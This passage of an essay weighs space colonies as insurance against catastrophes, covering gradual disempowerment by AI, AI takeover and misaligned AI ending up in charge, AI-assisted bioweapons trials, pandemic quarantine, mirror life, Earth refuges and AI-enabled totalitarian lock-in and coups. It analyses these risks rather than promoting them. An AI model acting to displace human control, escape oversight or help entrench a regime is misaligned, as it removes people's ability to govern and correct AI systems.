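Human labor is far more expensive on another world. NASA plans to send roughly 5,500 kg of supplies so that four people can spend 30 days on the Moon. That is 46 kg per person per day, or almost 6 kg for each hour of an eight-hour shift. A 100 kg robot that did the same work would save its own weight in cargo in about 17 hours. This estimate is too favorable to the robot, because some of those supplies keep the base itself running, and robots also need power and spare parts. But even if it took fifty times as long, the robot would save its own weight in about five weeks of continuous work.

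Safety is an even stronger reason to replace human operators with AI. Duvenaud says that once machines are better surgeons, letting a person operate will look as irresponsible as letting a child do it. In a colony, the same reasoning applies to running the air supply. Suppose that human operators have a 1% chance each year of making a mistake that kills everyone, and that an AI has a 0.1% chance. Over fifty years, the colony's chance of dying is about 40% with the human operators and 5% with the AI, so few parents would vote to keep humans in charge.

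*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, suggests that people will have to compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI working alone. If those teams work faster but their output reflects human values less well, economically important work can gradually move further from what people want, even while humans still hold the jobs. A village with the equivalent of only forty full-time workers would be under great pressure to work this way. An engineer there who looks after six systems she only partly understands will usually accept the AI assistant's recommendation.

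Colonists might also lose influence over their culture. *Memetic Capture* (2026) distinguishes three changes: AI makes more of the stories and music, it selects more of what people see, and it replaces people as the partners with whom others discuss their beliefs. A colony of 10,000 can't produce many films, so its residents would watch what Earth sends or what their own AI makes. The third change might be the hardest to resist. In a settlement of 110 people, the only therapist may also be your neighbour and your boss's wife, so an AI could be the only confidant you don't also see socially.

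The colony's government would also have less need of its residents. On Mars, unlike on Earth, someone has to pay for an unemployed person's air, as well as their water, heat and shielding. If robots do the mining and maintenance, the residents become the most expensive part of the colony, and its owner might reasonably question whether to keep supporting them.

### Data centres before cities

One company, SpaceX, already has the rockets, the AI and the plans for a colony. It took over xAI, Musk's AI company, in early 2026. Jacobs, in *Elon Musk merges xAI into SpaceX with plans for space-based AI infrastructure*, reports that SpaceX has applied to launch up to a million satellites as solar-powered data centres in low Earth orbit. Musk calculates that launching a million tons of them a year, with 100 kilowatts of computing per ton, would add 100 gigawatts of AI capacity annually. That is more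 than 300 times the mass that rockets put into orbit in 2025, a record year in which they carried about 3,000 tons of cargo in total, according to Telepolis' *SpaceX przejmuje xAI. Centra danych trafią na orbitę*.

Musk told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2026 that within 36 months, space would be the cheapest place to run AI. Patel objected that energy is only 10 to 15% of the cost of a data centre and that chips in orbit are hard to repair. Musk answered that chips are reliable once early faults have shown up, and that the real problem on Earth is getting enough electricity. "The only place you can really scale is space," he said. In June, Tech Times' *SpaceX AI1 Orbital Data Center Bets on Space Power and Cooling* (2026) described the design of the first such satellite, the 150-kilowatt AI1, and called its economics unproven.

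These are plans, and Musk's plans usually run late. He wants a launch every hour, but Starship had flown only 15 times by November 2026. Satellites in low orbit also depend on Earth for every replacement, so they are far from being a settlement.

But the plans are good evidence that industry would come before settlement. The largest industry now proposed for space needs no residents. Telepolis reports that the industry's profits are meant to fund Moon bases and cities on Mars, and that factories on the Moon could build more satellites from local materials. A lunar city founded this way would belong to an AI company from the start, and its main business would be building computers. If money ran short, the company could close the housing and keep the factory running.

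When SpaceX announced the merger, it described a mission to "make a sentient sun to understand the Universe" and to carry consciousness to the stars. Musk also argues that settling Mars would help preserve consciousness. If machines can be conscious, he could achieve both aims without any humans living beyond Earth.

### No day to cut the link

A slow catastrophe would give colonists more time to build with AI's help, so the survival chance, s, could be higher for gradual disempowerment than for a sudden takeover. How much higher depends on how long disempowerment takes. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz warns that "gradual" only means gradual compared with the usual takeover story, and that the whole process could still take only a few years.

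The same slowness makes it hard to decide when to leave. After a takeover, colonists might notice that Earth had gone silent or that its messages had become strange. During gradual disempowerment, Earth would look rich and busy. Elections would continue, new medicines would arrive every year, and relatives would write that life was good, which would be true for some of them, at least for a while.

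Suppose that each year a colony hands over to AI 3% of the tasks people still do. The change in any one year is barely noticeable, and each handover probably improves something. After 23 years, people do about half of what they did at the start, and hardly anyone under forty has ever been paid to do the tasks that were handed over first. If running the water plant was one of those tasks, and the colony's council only then decides to cut ties with Earth's AI, it may need retired workers to explain how the plant works.

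So as colonists gain more reasons to leave, they also have more to lose by leaving. They could try to decide in advance when to leave, for example by promising to cut their ties when wages fall below a third of Earth's income. But wages might fall because people had chosen to retire early on their investments, which is what Davidson hopes for. The council, helped by AI advisers, would then argue about what the drop meant.

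Cutting ties with Earth also does nothing about machines already in the colony. Colonists who broke with Earth but kept automating for the same reasons as before would still lose control, a little later and independently of Earth. Because gradual disempowerment can arise within a colony, the best defence is a rule about how the colonists themselves live.

### A colony that limits AI

A group of people could found a colony that restricted AI by law or as a matter of faith. A small group could agree on the rules more easily than eight billion people can. The colonists would start in control, and distance would spare them some of the competition that pushes people on Earth to automate. If they kept the restrictions in place, they would still govern themselves even if Earth handed every decision to machines. I can't think of another argument for colonies as insurance against AI that depends so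 little on escaping or defeating anyone.

 The plan has four conditions, though, and all of them are demanding.

People would have to run the life support, which is practical only if failures happen slowly enough for them to respond. A person breathes out about half a cubic metre of carbon dioxide a day. If each colonist has 50 cubic metres of air at normal pressure and the scrubbers fail, the carbon dioxide level reaches 3% in three days, enough to cause headaches and breathlessness. With 1,000 cubic metres each, it takes about two months. A colony with huge, half-empty domes, simple pumps and several separate air supplies could survive a lot of human error, but it would cost far more to build than a cramped one run by an AI.

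The colonists would have to do without Earth's AI as well as their own. Freight costs would protect the colony's furniture makers from competition, but not its doctors, because a diagnosis from an AI on Earth costs almost nothing to send. The law would therefore need to cover services as well as machines. It would also need to specify which computers are allowed, since even a pump controller is a computer. A limit on computing hardware would be easier to enforce than a limit on software, because advanced chips would have to arrive by ship or come from a local factory that inspectors could visit.

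Founders might build the colony with AI and stop using the AI afterwards. That would raise s only if people learned to run and repair everything while the AI was still there to teach them, and then switched it off even though their children had depended on it to survive.

The colonists' descendants would also have to agree, and there would have to be no faster-growing rival close enough to absorb them. If a colony and its neighbour started at the same size, and the colony grew at 2% a year while the neighbour grew at 20%, the colony would be less than a three-thousandth of its neighbour's size after fifty years. Japan's rulers restricted foreign contact for over two centuries, until American warships arrived in 1853 and Japan had no comparable fleet to drive them away.

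If each of the four conditions independently has a 70% chance of holding for a century, the chance that all four hold is 24%, so c is 0.76. A colony with these odds would be a poor refuge, but a better one than a colony that automates as fast as it can.

### What the Amish have that a colony would not

People who want to limit AI often look to the Amish, Christian communities in North America that decide together which technologies to accept. Many Amish groups allow a telephone in a shed by the road but not in the house, where it might interrupt family life. In the Berkman Klein Center's *The Amish approach to AI* (2024), the media scholar Ethan Zuckerman asks whether people could have "an Amish-inspired conversation" about what they want from AI and whether its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. The New Atlantis' *Why We Need Amistics for AI* takes the word "Amistics", which refers to such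 choices about technology, from Neal Stephenson's novel *Seveneves*. It opens with the novel's few thousand survivors in orbit, where a social media mob stirs up a rebellion.

The Amish have refused useful technology for generations, yet their numbers double roughly every twenty years. But the essay *you can always choose the buggy* (2026) argues that they survive because "modern America lets them exist", since they occupy little land and don't compete for anything that matters to the powerful. In 1972, for instance, they needed the Supreme Court's permission to take their children out of school after the eighth grade. They can also use modern hospitals, and they can refuse to fight because the rest of the country defends them.

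Space would give a colony more room than the Amish have. Duvenaud imagines a commune of ten to a hundred people who have opted out of the machine economy and live happily on an acre of land. Eventually others come to see them as "criminally decadent", because the same land and energy could support millions of digital minds. On Mars, no neighbour would want a colony's land for a long time. The colonists could also control what people brought in much more easily than a farming village can.

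This advantage might not last. In the same interview, the host, Rob Wiblin, suggests that machines could leave Earth to people because space has so much more energy and material. If he is right, colonists would be leaving the planet that machines might set aside for them and moving to where the machines would expand. Duvenaud compares people to monkeys in a jungle beside a growing city. A single government could protect the jungle, but if the city grows piecemeal, somebody will eventually want the last trees. A colony would need similar protection, and an agreement strong enough to reserve part of Mars for people could probably reserve part of Earth too.

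A space colony would also lack two things that help the Amish. First, an Amish farmer can survive the failure of a tractor substitute, but an equipment failure in a colony could cut off the air. Second, Amish people who reject the rules can leave. Perhaps 15% of Amish children do, so those who stay mostly accept the rules. A colony's dissenters would have nowhere to go. If 15% of each generation turned against the limits on AI and their descendants did the same, opponents would be a majority after five generations. The founders' heirs could then give up the limits or keep them through tyranny.

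### Whether a free colony could help Earth

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts surviving humans as permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and have no realistic way to restore it. If a colony governed itself, humanity as a whole would not have lost all its influence. The colony would protect people on Earth from permanent disempowerment only if it gave them a realistic way to regain their own influence.

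An example can have a strong effect when the people who see it have some power. East Germans watched West German television for decades, and in 1989 so many of them left and so many marched that their government, which needed them to run the factories and hospitals, gave way. An economy run by machines would keep going even if everyone left or went on strike. News of the colony might not even reach many people, because AI systems would choose most of what they saw.

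The recovery chance, r, therefore depends on when people on Earth try to take back control. If they can still pass and enforce laws, a colony could help them bring people back into jobs that AI had taken over. It would be one of the few places where people still ran courts, hospitals and power stations without AI, and its engineers and nurses could teach by video despite the signal delay. This teaching might be more useful than any archive.

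Later, when machines run the army and the economy, the colony would need the power to compel them. A colony that had stayed free by limiting AI would have given up the industry that could provide that power. Its people might govern themselves for centuries without ever being able to help Earth. They would at least be in less danger than the survivors of a takeover, because no single AI would be planning to stop them. They could keep writing to Earth openly for as long as anyone there could act on their messages.

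## Misuse of AI for mass harm

People can also cause a catastrophe with AI that does exactly what they ask. They might use it to engineer a pathogen, fight a war, or attack the computers that run power grids and water supplies. These harms kill in different ways, and a colony is more exposed to some than to others.

An engineered pathogen might be deadlier or spread more easily than any natural one, but it can reach Mars only by ship, on a carrier such as a person, an animal or a crate.

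AI could help start a war by mistaking a harmless radar signal for an attack, or by advising leaders faster than anyone can check the advice. A 1979 US government report, cited in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?* (Beckstead, 2015), estimated that all-out nuclear war between the United States and Russia would kill 35 to 77% of Americans and 20 to 40% of Russians within 30 days. Many more people might starve later, because smoke and dust would block sunlight and ruin harvests around the world. A colony would be out of range of existing nuclear weapons and probably a low-priority target, according to *Should We Colonize Space To Mitigate X-Risk?* (Nick D and Rob S, 2019), a debate between an advocate of colonies and an advocate of shelters on Earth.

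In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability. If attackers used such a model to cut off a continent's electricity for months, many people would die for lack of clean water, medicine and food deliveries. Most people with wells and fields would survive, and it's hard to see how the attack could kill everyone. But malware can reach Mars in minutes. If a colony's air pumps use the same controllers as a water plant on Earth, malware written for the plant could stop the pumps even if the attackers didn't intend to target the colony.

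### How much AI helps to make a biological weapon

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether AI helps beginners in a laboratory. In the summer of 2025, the researchers gave 153 people, mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience, eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading chatbots with their safety classifiers switched off. The other half could use only the internet. The tasks resembled the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence but used a harmless virus. Nobody taught either group how to do them. The assessors did not know who had used AI.

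Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, and so did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Chance could easily produce that difference, and two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. The researchers had expected about 40% to succeed with AI and 19% without. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

Other results suggest that AI may help a little. The AI group got further at 21 of the 22 stages tracked, and 69% of its members succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the internet group. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though the true figure could plausibly be from 0.74 to 2.6. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot.

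In June 2026 Anthropic published a system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons.

This is consistent with the trial. Hong and colleagues tested how well beginners could do practical tasks, using models that are now more than a year old. Anthropic was assessing how a newer model could help people who already have money, staff and equipment. Such people can recognise a wrong answer and know what to ask next, which Hong and colleagues suspect their beginners could not do. A threshold decision also mainly determines which safeguards a company thinks it needs, and doesn't measure how many people could now make a weapon.

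Neither result is an estimate of the worst case. Hong and colleagues warn against using theirs that way, partly because better models and tools have appeared since. Their participants also did not have to buy materials, set up a laboratory or combine the separate steps into one project, as a real attacker would. For a colony, skilled and well-funded groups matter more than beginners, because making a pathogen that could get past a careful quarantine would probably take expertise.

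### What a six-month voyage would catch

*The goodness of being multi-planetary*, a post on Oxford University's Practical Ethics blog, also makes Musk's point that the voyage acts as a quarantine. The argument works well for a disease that causes symptoms quickly. Suppose one of 100 passengers boards with an infection that causes symptoms after two weeks. The people he infects fall ill around the fourth week, and a six-month voyage has time for about a dozen rounds of infection. The colonists would know about the outbreak long before the ship arrived. Someone might still be infectious on arrival, so they would isolate the passengers from the colony until, say, six weeks had passed without a new case.

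A disease that causes no symptoms for years would defeat this arrangement. HIV typically takes about ten years to make an untreated person seriously ill, and it had reached several continents before doctors first described AIDS in 1981. Launch windows to Mars open every 26 months, so if an engineered disease caused no symptoms for three years, at least one fleet would leave before the first patient on Earth fell ill. If 1% of people carried the disease when a ship with 100 passengers left, there would be a 63% chance that at least one passenger had it.

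Colonists could quarantine newcomers for years, but few people would move to Mars if they had to go through that. Colonists could also test everyone, although tests for known diseases would miss a new one. Sequencing all the genetic material in a blood sample might reveal something unfamiliar without showing whether it was dangerous. However, nobody knows whether a disease could stay silent for years, spread quickly and then kill nearly everyone. HIV can stay silent for years, but it spreads fairly slowly.

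Cargo is harder to quarantine than people because it doesn't fall ill. Some bacteria form spores that survive for decades, and cold can preserve viruses. Colonists could heat or irradiate steel and spare parts, but the same treatment would ruin seeds, livestock and many medicines, which a young colony would particularly need. A crop disease that arrived with the seeds could cause a famine without infecting anyone. Colonists could first grow each new batch of seeds in a separate greenhouse, but that would take a season.

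Some ships would already be on their way to the colony when news of an outbreak arrived, and they would not have enough fuel to turn back. The humane solution is to quarantine all new arrivals in a separate settlement with its own air, water and food. The colony would need to have it ready before an outbreak. In years without one, the settlement would be half empty while families elsewhere in the colony shared rooms, so some colonists would propose using it as ordinary housing.

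Quarantine also does little against people who want to kill the colonists. Practical Ethics notes that humans, unlike nature, fairly regularly make plans that get around our precautions. A group that wanted to end the human species would know about the colony and might try to place a member among the settlers. Quarantine would not stop that person, who would arrive healthy. But most people who commit mass murder hate some government or group rather than everyone, and they would have no reason to attack a colony on Mars.

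Combining the chances for each route gives an estimate of the reach, c, the chance that the catastrophe also destroys or captures the colony. Suppose that a pandemic has a 5% chance of arriving with a passenger, 3% with cargo and 10% through a deliberate attack. If the routes are independent, c is 1 − 0.95 × 0.97 × 0.9, or about 0.17. If the disease spreads before it causes symptoms, and so has a 60% chance of arriving with a passenger, c rises to about 0.65. The numbers are invented, but they suggest that a colony's protection depends heavily on how soon infected people fall ill.

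### Places that kept COVID-19 out

Some places on Earth have already tried to be refuges from a pandemic. *Pandemic Refuges* (Baum and Adams, 2022) studied China and Western Australia during the first two years of COVID-19. By January 18, 2022, Western Australia had reported 49 cases per 100,000 people, while New South Wales, in eastern Australia, had reported about 8,000. Western Australia had closed its borders even to other Australians, but it kept exporting iron ore and was the only Australian state whose economy grew in 2019–2020.

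Baum and Adams call such a place an "open" refuge because it still trades with outsiders, whereas a "closed" refuge has no contact with them. An open refuge must be able to stamp out any cases that get in. For example, after two people brought the virus across the border from Myanmar, the Chinese authorities tested more than 280,000 local residents.

The Omicron variant was too infectious for this approach. Cases were already rising in Western Australia when the state opened its borders in March 2022. By then, vaccination had made the disease less dangerous. China kept its policy, and the lockdown in Shanghai was so strict that food ran short. Baum and Adams suggest that only a closed refuge may be able to keep out something as infectious as Omicron.

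A Mars colony could be much more closed than Western Australia was, since its few visitors would arrive after months in sealed cabins. But if one infected person got through, the colonists would all be breathing recycled air indoors, with no countryside to escape to.

### Why this threat suits a refuge

People in a refuge from a pandemic only have to outlast it. If each infected person normally infects five others, an outbreak starts to shrink once people have less than a fifth of their usual contact, whether because they stay at home or because most of them are dead. Among a few scattered survivors, many diseases would die out within months unless they also lived in animals. Wars also end eventually, and malware stops when the last computer running it loses power.

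The people responsible might survive, and others might still have the same AI models and the skills to use them. But a ruined world would have fewer laboratories and fewer people to misuse them. Of the four threats, a colony is most likely to escape this one.

The features that help colonists survive also help people on Earth, which weakens the insurance argument. Beckstead describes building a refuge as a bet that a catastrophe will happen, that people in the refuge will survive it, and that they can then help civilisation recover when nobody outside could. He reviewed the catastrophes other writers had proposed and found hardly any in which people in a refuge would plausibly be the only survivors. The possible exceptions were a pathogen engineered to kill everyone and a radioactive bomb built for the same purpose. Even a terrible pandemic would probably miss some of the more than 100 peoples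 who live with almost no outside contact.

The formula for the chance that everyone is lost has so far assumed that nobody on Earth escapes. For misuse it needs another factor. Let e be the chance that some group on Earth comes through. If this is independent of what happens to the colony, the chance that everyone is lost is

p(1 − e)[1 − s(1 − c)].

Suppose p, the chance of the catastrophe, is 10%, s, the chance that an independent colony exists in time, is 0.5, and c is 0.2. If e is 0.95, the chance of losing everyone is 0.5% without a colony and 0.3% with one. The colony still removes two fifths of the risk, but the risk was already small, so the reduction is only 0.2 percentage points.

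The right value of e depends on what the survivors must be able to do. Hunters in a remote forest would keep the species alive but might never rebuild an industrial civilisation. Beckstead thinks people in well-stocked refuges might be more likely to rebuild one. If e is 0.95 for survival, it might be only 0.7 for recovery. With the other numbers unchanged, a colony would then reduce the danger from 3% to 1.8%. The case for a colony is therefore stronger for recovery than for survival, provided that the colony includes engineers and doctors as well as farmers.

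### When the supply ships stop

None of this applies to a colony that still depends on deliveries. A pandemic could kill the launch crews, a war could destroy the launch sites, and a cyberattack could stop the factories that make spare parts. The colony could lose its supplies even if no germ, missile or malware reached it.

Suppose 10,000 colonists eat 5,500 tonnes of food a year and keep two years' supply, or 11,000 tonnes, in store. If they grow 80% of what they eat, they take 1,100 tonnes a year from the store, so it lasts ten years. If they grow only 20%, it lasts two and a half years, only slightly longer than the normal gap between launch windows.

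Whether they live then depends on how quickly Earth recovers. If launches stop for five years on average and are equally likely to resume at any moment, the chance that food runs out before launches resume is about 14% for the colony that grows most of its own and 61% for the other. These estimates count only food, and a colony that cannot make medicines or replacement valves might run out of those first.

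Until a Mars colony can survive without Earth, it is more fragile than civilisation on Earth, and a disaster that killed one in ten people on Earth could kill everyone on Mars.

### Shelters on Earth

*Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes* (Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra, 2015) lists the qualities of a good refuge. It should be isolated and self-sufficient, people should live in it all the time because nobody knows when disaster will strike, and it should have enough people to start again. It should also be able to monitor the outside world and, preferably, be secret, so that desperate outsiders don't overrun it. The paper's "gold standard" is complete isolation from Earth's surface. A space colony meets this standard, but so does a refuge deep underground or under water. Such a refuge could make food chemically, which takes less energy than growing it under lamps, and release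 its waste heat into groundwater or ice.

Nobody has built a refuge like that, but some existing places would provide some of the same protection. Most of the details in the table come from Beckstead.

| Place | People | How long it could hold out | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss public shelters | Most of the Swiss population | About 4½ months of food | People have to come out soon |
| An American nuclear submarine | More than 100 | More than 90 days under water | Few women on board |
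| Commercial shelters | 8 to 200 adults each | 6 months to 5 years, according to the maker | Stored supplies run out |
| Peoples with little outside contact | More than 100 groups | Indefinitely | Little resistance to common diseases, no industry |
| Australia | About 26 million | Indefinitely, since it has surplus food and energy | It must close its borders in time |

Australia's place in this table comes from research on island refuges. According to the University of Otago, its researchers scored island nations by population, location, resources and society to find where people with technical skills could wait out an engineered pandemic and then repopulate the world. Australia came first. *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes* (2018) also rates islands well against biological risks but notes that they are exposed to tsunamis and bird-borne diseases.

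A country of 26 million people has universities, mines, farms and hospitals, and we already know that children grow up healthy there. A Mars colony of 10,000 people would need centuries to reach that size.

Rob Wiblin, quoted on Arbital, objects to space refuges because "you can get something similarly valuable on Earth for a fraction of the price". Nick D and Rob S compared the costs. Musk had estimated that a self-sustaining civilisation of a million people on Mars would cost between $100 billion and $10 trillion. Scaled down to 16,000 people, that is $1.6 billion to $160 billion, which covers only transport. They imagined housing the same number of people on Earth in a sealed building the size of the Pentagon, for about $1 billion.

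The Earth estimate leaves out the cost of producing food and energy in isolation, and the Mars estimate leaves out the cost of the buildings. Scaling by population also assumes that 16,000 people would need only 1.6% as much equipment as a million, which is unlikely because they would need many of the same factories. Overall, the error probably favors Mars, so the conclusion still holds. The advocate of space colonies conceded that people should build shelters on Earth first.

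Practicing life in a sealed habitat is also much safer on Earth. Eight people spent two years sealed inside Biosphere 2, a giant greenhouse in Arizona. Over 16 months, bacteria in its rich soil lowered the oxygen level from 20.9% to 14.5%, and the crew had trouble climbing stairs and doing arithmetic. Staff outside pumped in more oxygen, but on Mars there would have been no one outside to do that.

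Nick D and Rob S point out that a space colony might survive budget cuts better than a shelter on Earth would. A government can close a shelter whenever it needs to save money, but bringing thousands of colonists home would cost billions and take years. This advantage is weaker for a colony that depends on supplies from Earth, because a government could end it cheaply by no longer paying for supply ships.

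### Dangers nobody foresaw

The main reply to Wiblin is that a distant colony also protects against dangers nobody has thought of. One participant in the Arbital debate compares it to a backup server, since a single server can fail for a reason you didn't anticipate, however reliable you think you have made it. Practical Ethics adds that people now create new risks much faster than nature does, so today's list is unlikely to be complete. Gottlieb (2019), in *Space Colonization and Existential Risk*, argues that distance alone lets a Mars colony hedge against more dangers, including pandemics, than measures on Earth can.

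Gottlieb supports this partly by citing Beckstead's doubts about refuges on Earth, but many of those doubts also apply to Mars. For example, if people in remote forests would survive a plague anyway, humanity would need neither a bunker nor a colony to survive it.

Beckstead also answers the argument that refuges could protect against unforeseen dangers. Nearly all the known catastrophes would destroy a refuge, do too little damage for anyone to need one, or harm the environment for so long that waiting in a refuge would be pointless. He sees no reason to expect the unknown ones to be different.

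Since then, scientists have described a danger that was not on his list. Many of the molecules of life could exist in two forms, like left and right gloves, but life on Earth uses mostly one form of each. Mirror life would be made from the opposite forms. In December 2024, Adamala and colleagues' *Confronting risks of mirror life* warned against creating it, and a 299-page technical report set out the evidence. Several members of the group had previously hoped to create such organisms, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*.

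The concern is mainly about mirror bacteria. Immune systems recognise germs partly by the shape of their molecules, so mirror bacteria might escape detection in people, animals and plants and cause severe infections. Natural predators might not be able to eat them either. Mirror bacteria could use fewer of the nutrients around them, but the scientists think a sufficiently robust strain might thrive anyway. According to the technical report, quoted by Hanks in The Debrief, releasing mirror viruses to attack the bacteria would have "little realistic prospect of averting these large and irreversible harms".

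Nobody has made a mirror bacterium, so all of this is inference. In 2024 the group thought the ability to make one was at least a decade away. *Mirror life* (2025), a set of slides on planetary protection, gives 10 to 30 years. The Straits Times reports that progress in AI and synthetic biology is bringing it closer. Whoever makes one first might not mean any harm, but Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, also consider people who think they could control it as a weapon. According to a summary of their report in Homeland Security News Wire, they recommend prevention because containment may become impossible once the first experiment succeeds.

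Mirror bacteria could defeat most of the refuges in the table at once. If they spread through soil and water and killed crops and wild animals, neither remote peoples nor Australia would escape, and submarines would have to surface. In the formula, e might fall from 0.95 to nearly zero. Waiting would not help either, because the bacteria might never die out. Beckstead's argument that refuges are useless against lasting environmental damage applies to a bunker that relies on stored food, but a colony that can live indefinitely without Earth would not need Earth to recover.

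A sealed, self-sufficient settlement on Earth with filtered air might survive too. Suppose each such settlement has a 1% chance each year of a leak that lets the bacteria in. After a century, a given settlement has a 63% chance of being contaminated, but with ten independent settlements, the chance that at least one is still clean is 99%. After five centuries, the chance that at least one is still clean falls to about 6%. On Mars, leaks only let air out, so the risk of contamination stops accumulating once contact with Earth has ended.

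Mirror life is therefore the best example so far of a biological danger that makes distance from Earth worth paying for. The advantage takes centuries to become large, and it exists only if no ship carried the bacteria to Mars before anyone noticed them. It still makes sense to build sealed settlements on Earth first, since they would protect people during the first century at a lower price, and people would learn from them how to build the one on Mars.

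### Going back to Earth

After an ordinary pandemic or a war, Earth would still be a much better place to live than Mars, so the colonists would have to work out when they could safely return. Baum and Adams call this problem the "refuge endgame". Western Australia solved it by waiting until vaccines had made COVID-19 less dangerous. Colonists might do the same in a future pandemic if scientists on Earth sent them the virus's genetic sequence in time. The sequence of the COVID-19 virus is about 30,000 letters long, and sending it as plain text would take around two minutes even at the slow speed of the laser link from Earth to the Psyche spacecraft. The colony would also need a laboratory that could use the sequence to make a vaccine.

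Robots could land on Earth first to take samples. A few dozen volunteers could follow, bringing animals to test whether the disease was still present. The volunteers would have to agree not to return to Mars for years, because if they brought the disease back, it might kill everyone in the colony rather than just the few dozen of them.

Ordinary diseases would also be dangerous to colonists. People born on Mars might never have encountered measles or influenza, and would then be vulnerable to other people's infections, like the isolated peoples Beckstead describes. They would need vaccines against common diseases as well as the engineered one, since healthy survivors on Earth might carry either.

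How survivors lived on Earth would depend on how many there were. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Beckstead quotes, argues that 100 people could not support an industrial society, and perhaps not even a farming one. Machines would soon break and most books would be useless, so he suggests populating refuges with real hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers. Martian colonists, used to growing food in greenhouses, would know very little about rain, locusts or oxen. It would help them to bring seeds bred for open fields and to land near good soil and fresh water, even if the ruins of a city looked more useful. At 2% growth a year, 1,000 settlers would take about 800 years to reach eight billion.

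Such an empty planet is unlikely, though. Beckstead thinks that even after a social collapse, more than one person in 10,000 would very probably survive, or over 800,000 people today. A thousand colonists would add almost nothing to their numbers, food or skills. But scattered survivors may lack coordination, and Beckstead thinks refuges might help with that.

A colony could provide some of that without sending a ship. Its radio operators could tell people in one valley that there were doctors in the next, explain how to purify water, and read out instructions for restarting a power station. After a cyberattack, as after a partial takeover, they could also send clean copies of software. The survivors would need working receivers, but even a colony too poor to build a rocket could help. So r, the chance that the colony can restore what Earth lost, could be higher here than for any other threat.

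Mirror life would be an exception. Survivors outdoors might die before advice could help them, and farming outdoors would never become safe. Returning colonists would have to live in sealed buildings, as they did on Mars. They would have better gravity, plenty of air to filter and metal to salvage from old cities, but any leak could be fatal. They might reasonably prefer to stay on Mars and send robots to collect the metal.

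If many people had survived, the returning colonists would also need their permission to settle. The colonists would arrive with working rockets, medicine and computers, perhaps the only ones left, in countries where the good land was already being farmed. Survivors would soon see them as invaders if they gave orders, but if they asked to stay as guests, they might be given a little land and have many sick people to treat. Many other colonists, whose families had lived on Mars for generations, might see no reason to leave.

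## Totalitarian lock-in on Earth

Totalitarian governments have so far not lasted very long, and the economist Bryan Caplan calls this the best thing one can say about them (extracts from "The Totalitarian Threat", Econlib, 2005). The Soviet government killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin's death, and the Communist Party fell from power in 1991. After Mao died, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese resume relatively normal lives. Caplan still saw a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and last at least as long (Econlib, 2008). Spread evenly, that is about 0.5% a century. He made the estimate long before AI could do much of the work of government officials.

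Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue that AI could remove most of the causes that have brought down totalitarian governments. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, though it doesn't have to be superintelligent. They think that if most of the world's economic and military powers set up an institution with AGI and gave it the means to defend itself, the institution could pursue the same goals for millions of years, perhaps trillions. They claim this is feasible but say little about how likely it is.

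### How a regime could become permanent

A ruler who wants to control the distant future has to record his wishes. Writing is a poor way to do this, because nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible, for example, what they would have thought about a new technology. An AI that had spent years learning a ruler's views could answer new questions long after his death, and computers can store such an AI almost perfectly.

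Suppose it fits in one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, and each bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping in a year. A single copy would pick up about 8 million errors a year. If the regime keeps seven copies, compares them every year and corrects any bit that differs from the majority, an error survives only when at least four copies of the same bit flip in the same year. Over a million years, the chance that even one bit ends up wrong is about 1 in 3,600. This assumes that the copies fail independently, so the regime would have to keep them far apart.

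Perfect storage doesn't stop an AI from changing its goals as it learns. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that the regime could restart the original AI whenever an important question came up, brief several copies in different ways and let them argue. It could also reset its working AIs often and have other AIs supervise them. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, the philosopher Will MacAskill (2025) compares restarting the original AI to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the American constitution. He takes most of this part of his argument from Finnveden and colleagues, who admit that it is their least certain step and that they know of no way to rule out every source of drift. A regime that feared new ideas could ban research in philosophy, or even stop technological progress.

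The regime also has to make its AI loyal, and nobody yet knows how to do that reliably. Finnveden and colleagues think the problem is easier for a regime that already dominates the world, since it could use slow, expensive methods and ban any rival AI. If nobody solves it, they expect misaligned AI to end up in charge. A permanent human tyranny is therefore one of the things that could go wrong if the problem is solved. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) likewise lists the concentration of power and the lock-in of values separately from AI takeover.

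With loyal AI in place of officials and soldiers, a regime has much less to fear from revolt. Rebellions often succeed because the army joins in or stands aside, which an army of loyal machines wouldn't do. A general strike wouldn't hurt the regime either.

AI could also help a small group take power in the first place, as *AI-Enabled Coups*, a Forethought paper by Tom Davidson, Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, discusses. Suppose that a general needs a hundred officers for a coup, and each has a 5% chance of exposing the plot. The chance that it stays secret is about 0.6%. If AI does most of the officers' work and he needs only five people, the chance rises to 77%. After he takes power, the same AI systems also protect him from later coups.

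A ruler's death matters less too. Caplan thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s, or training an AI to imitate him closely, and then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. Longer life might help ordinary dictators less. Finnveden and colleagues cite Anders Sandberg's analysis, in which ending old age would keep the average dictator in power for only four more years, presumably because so many lose power in other ways.

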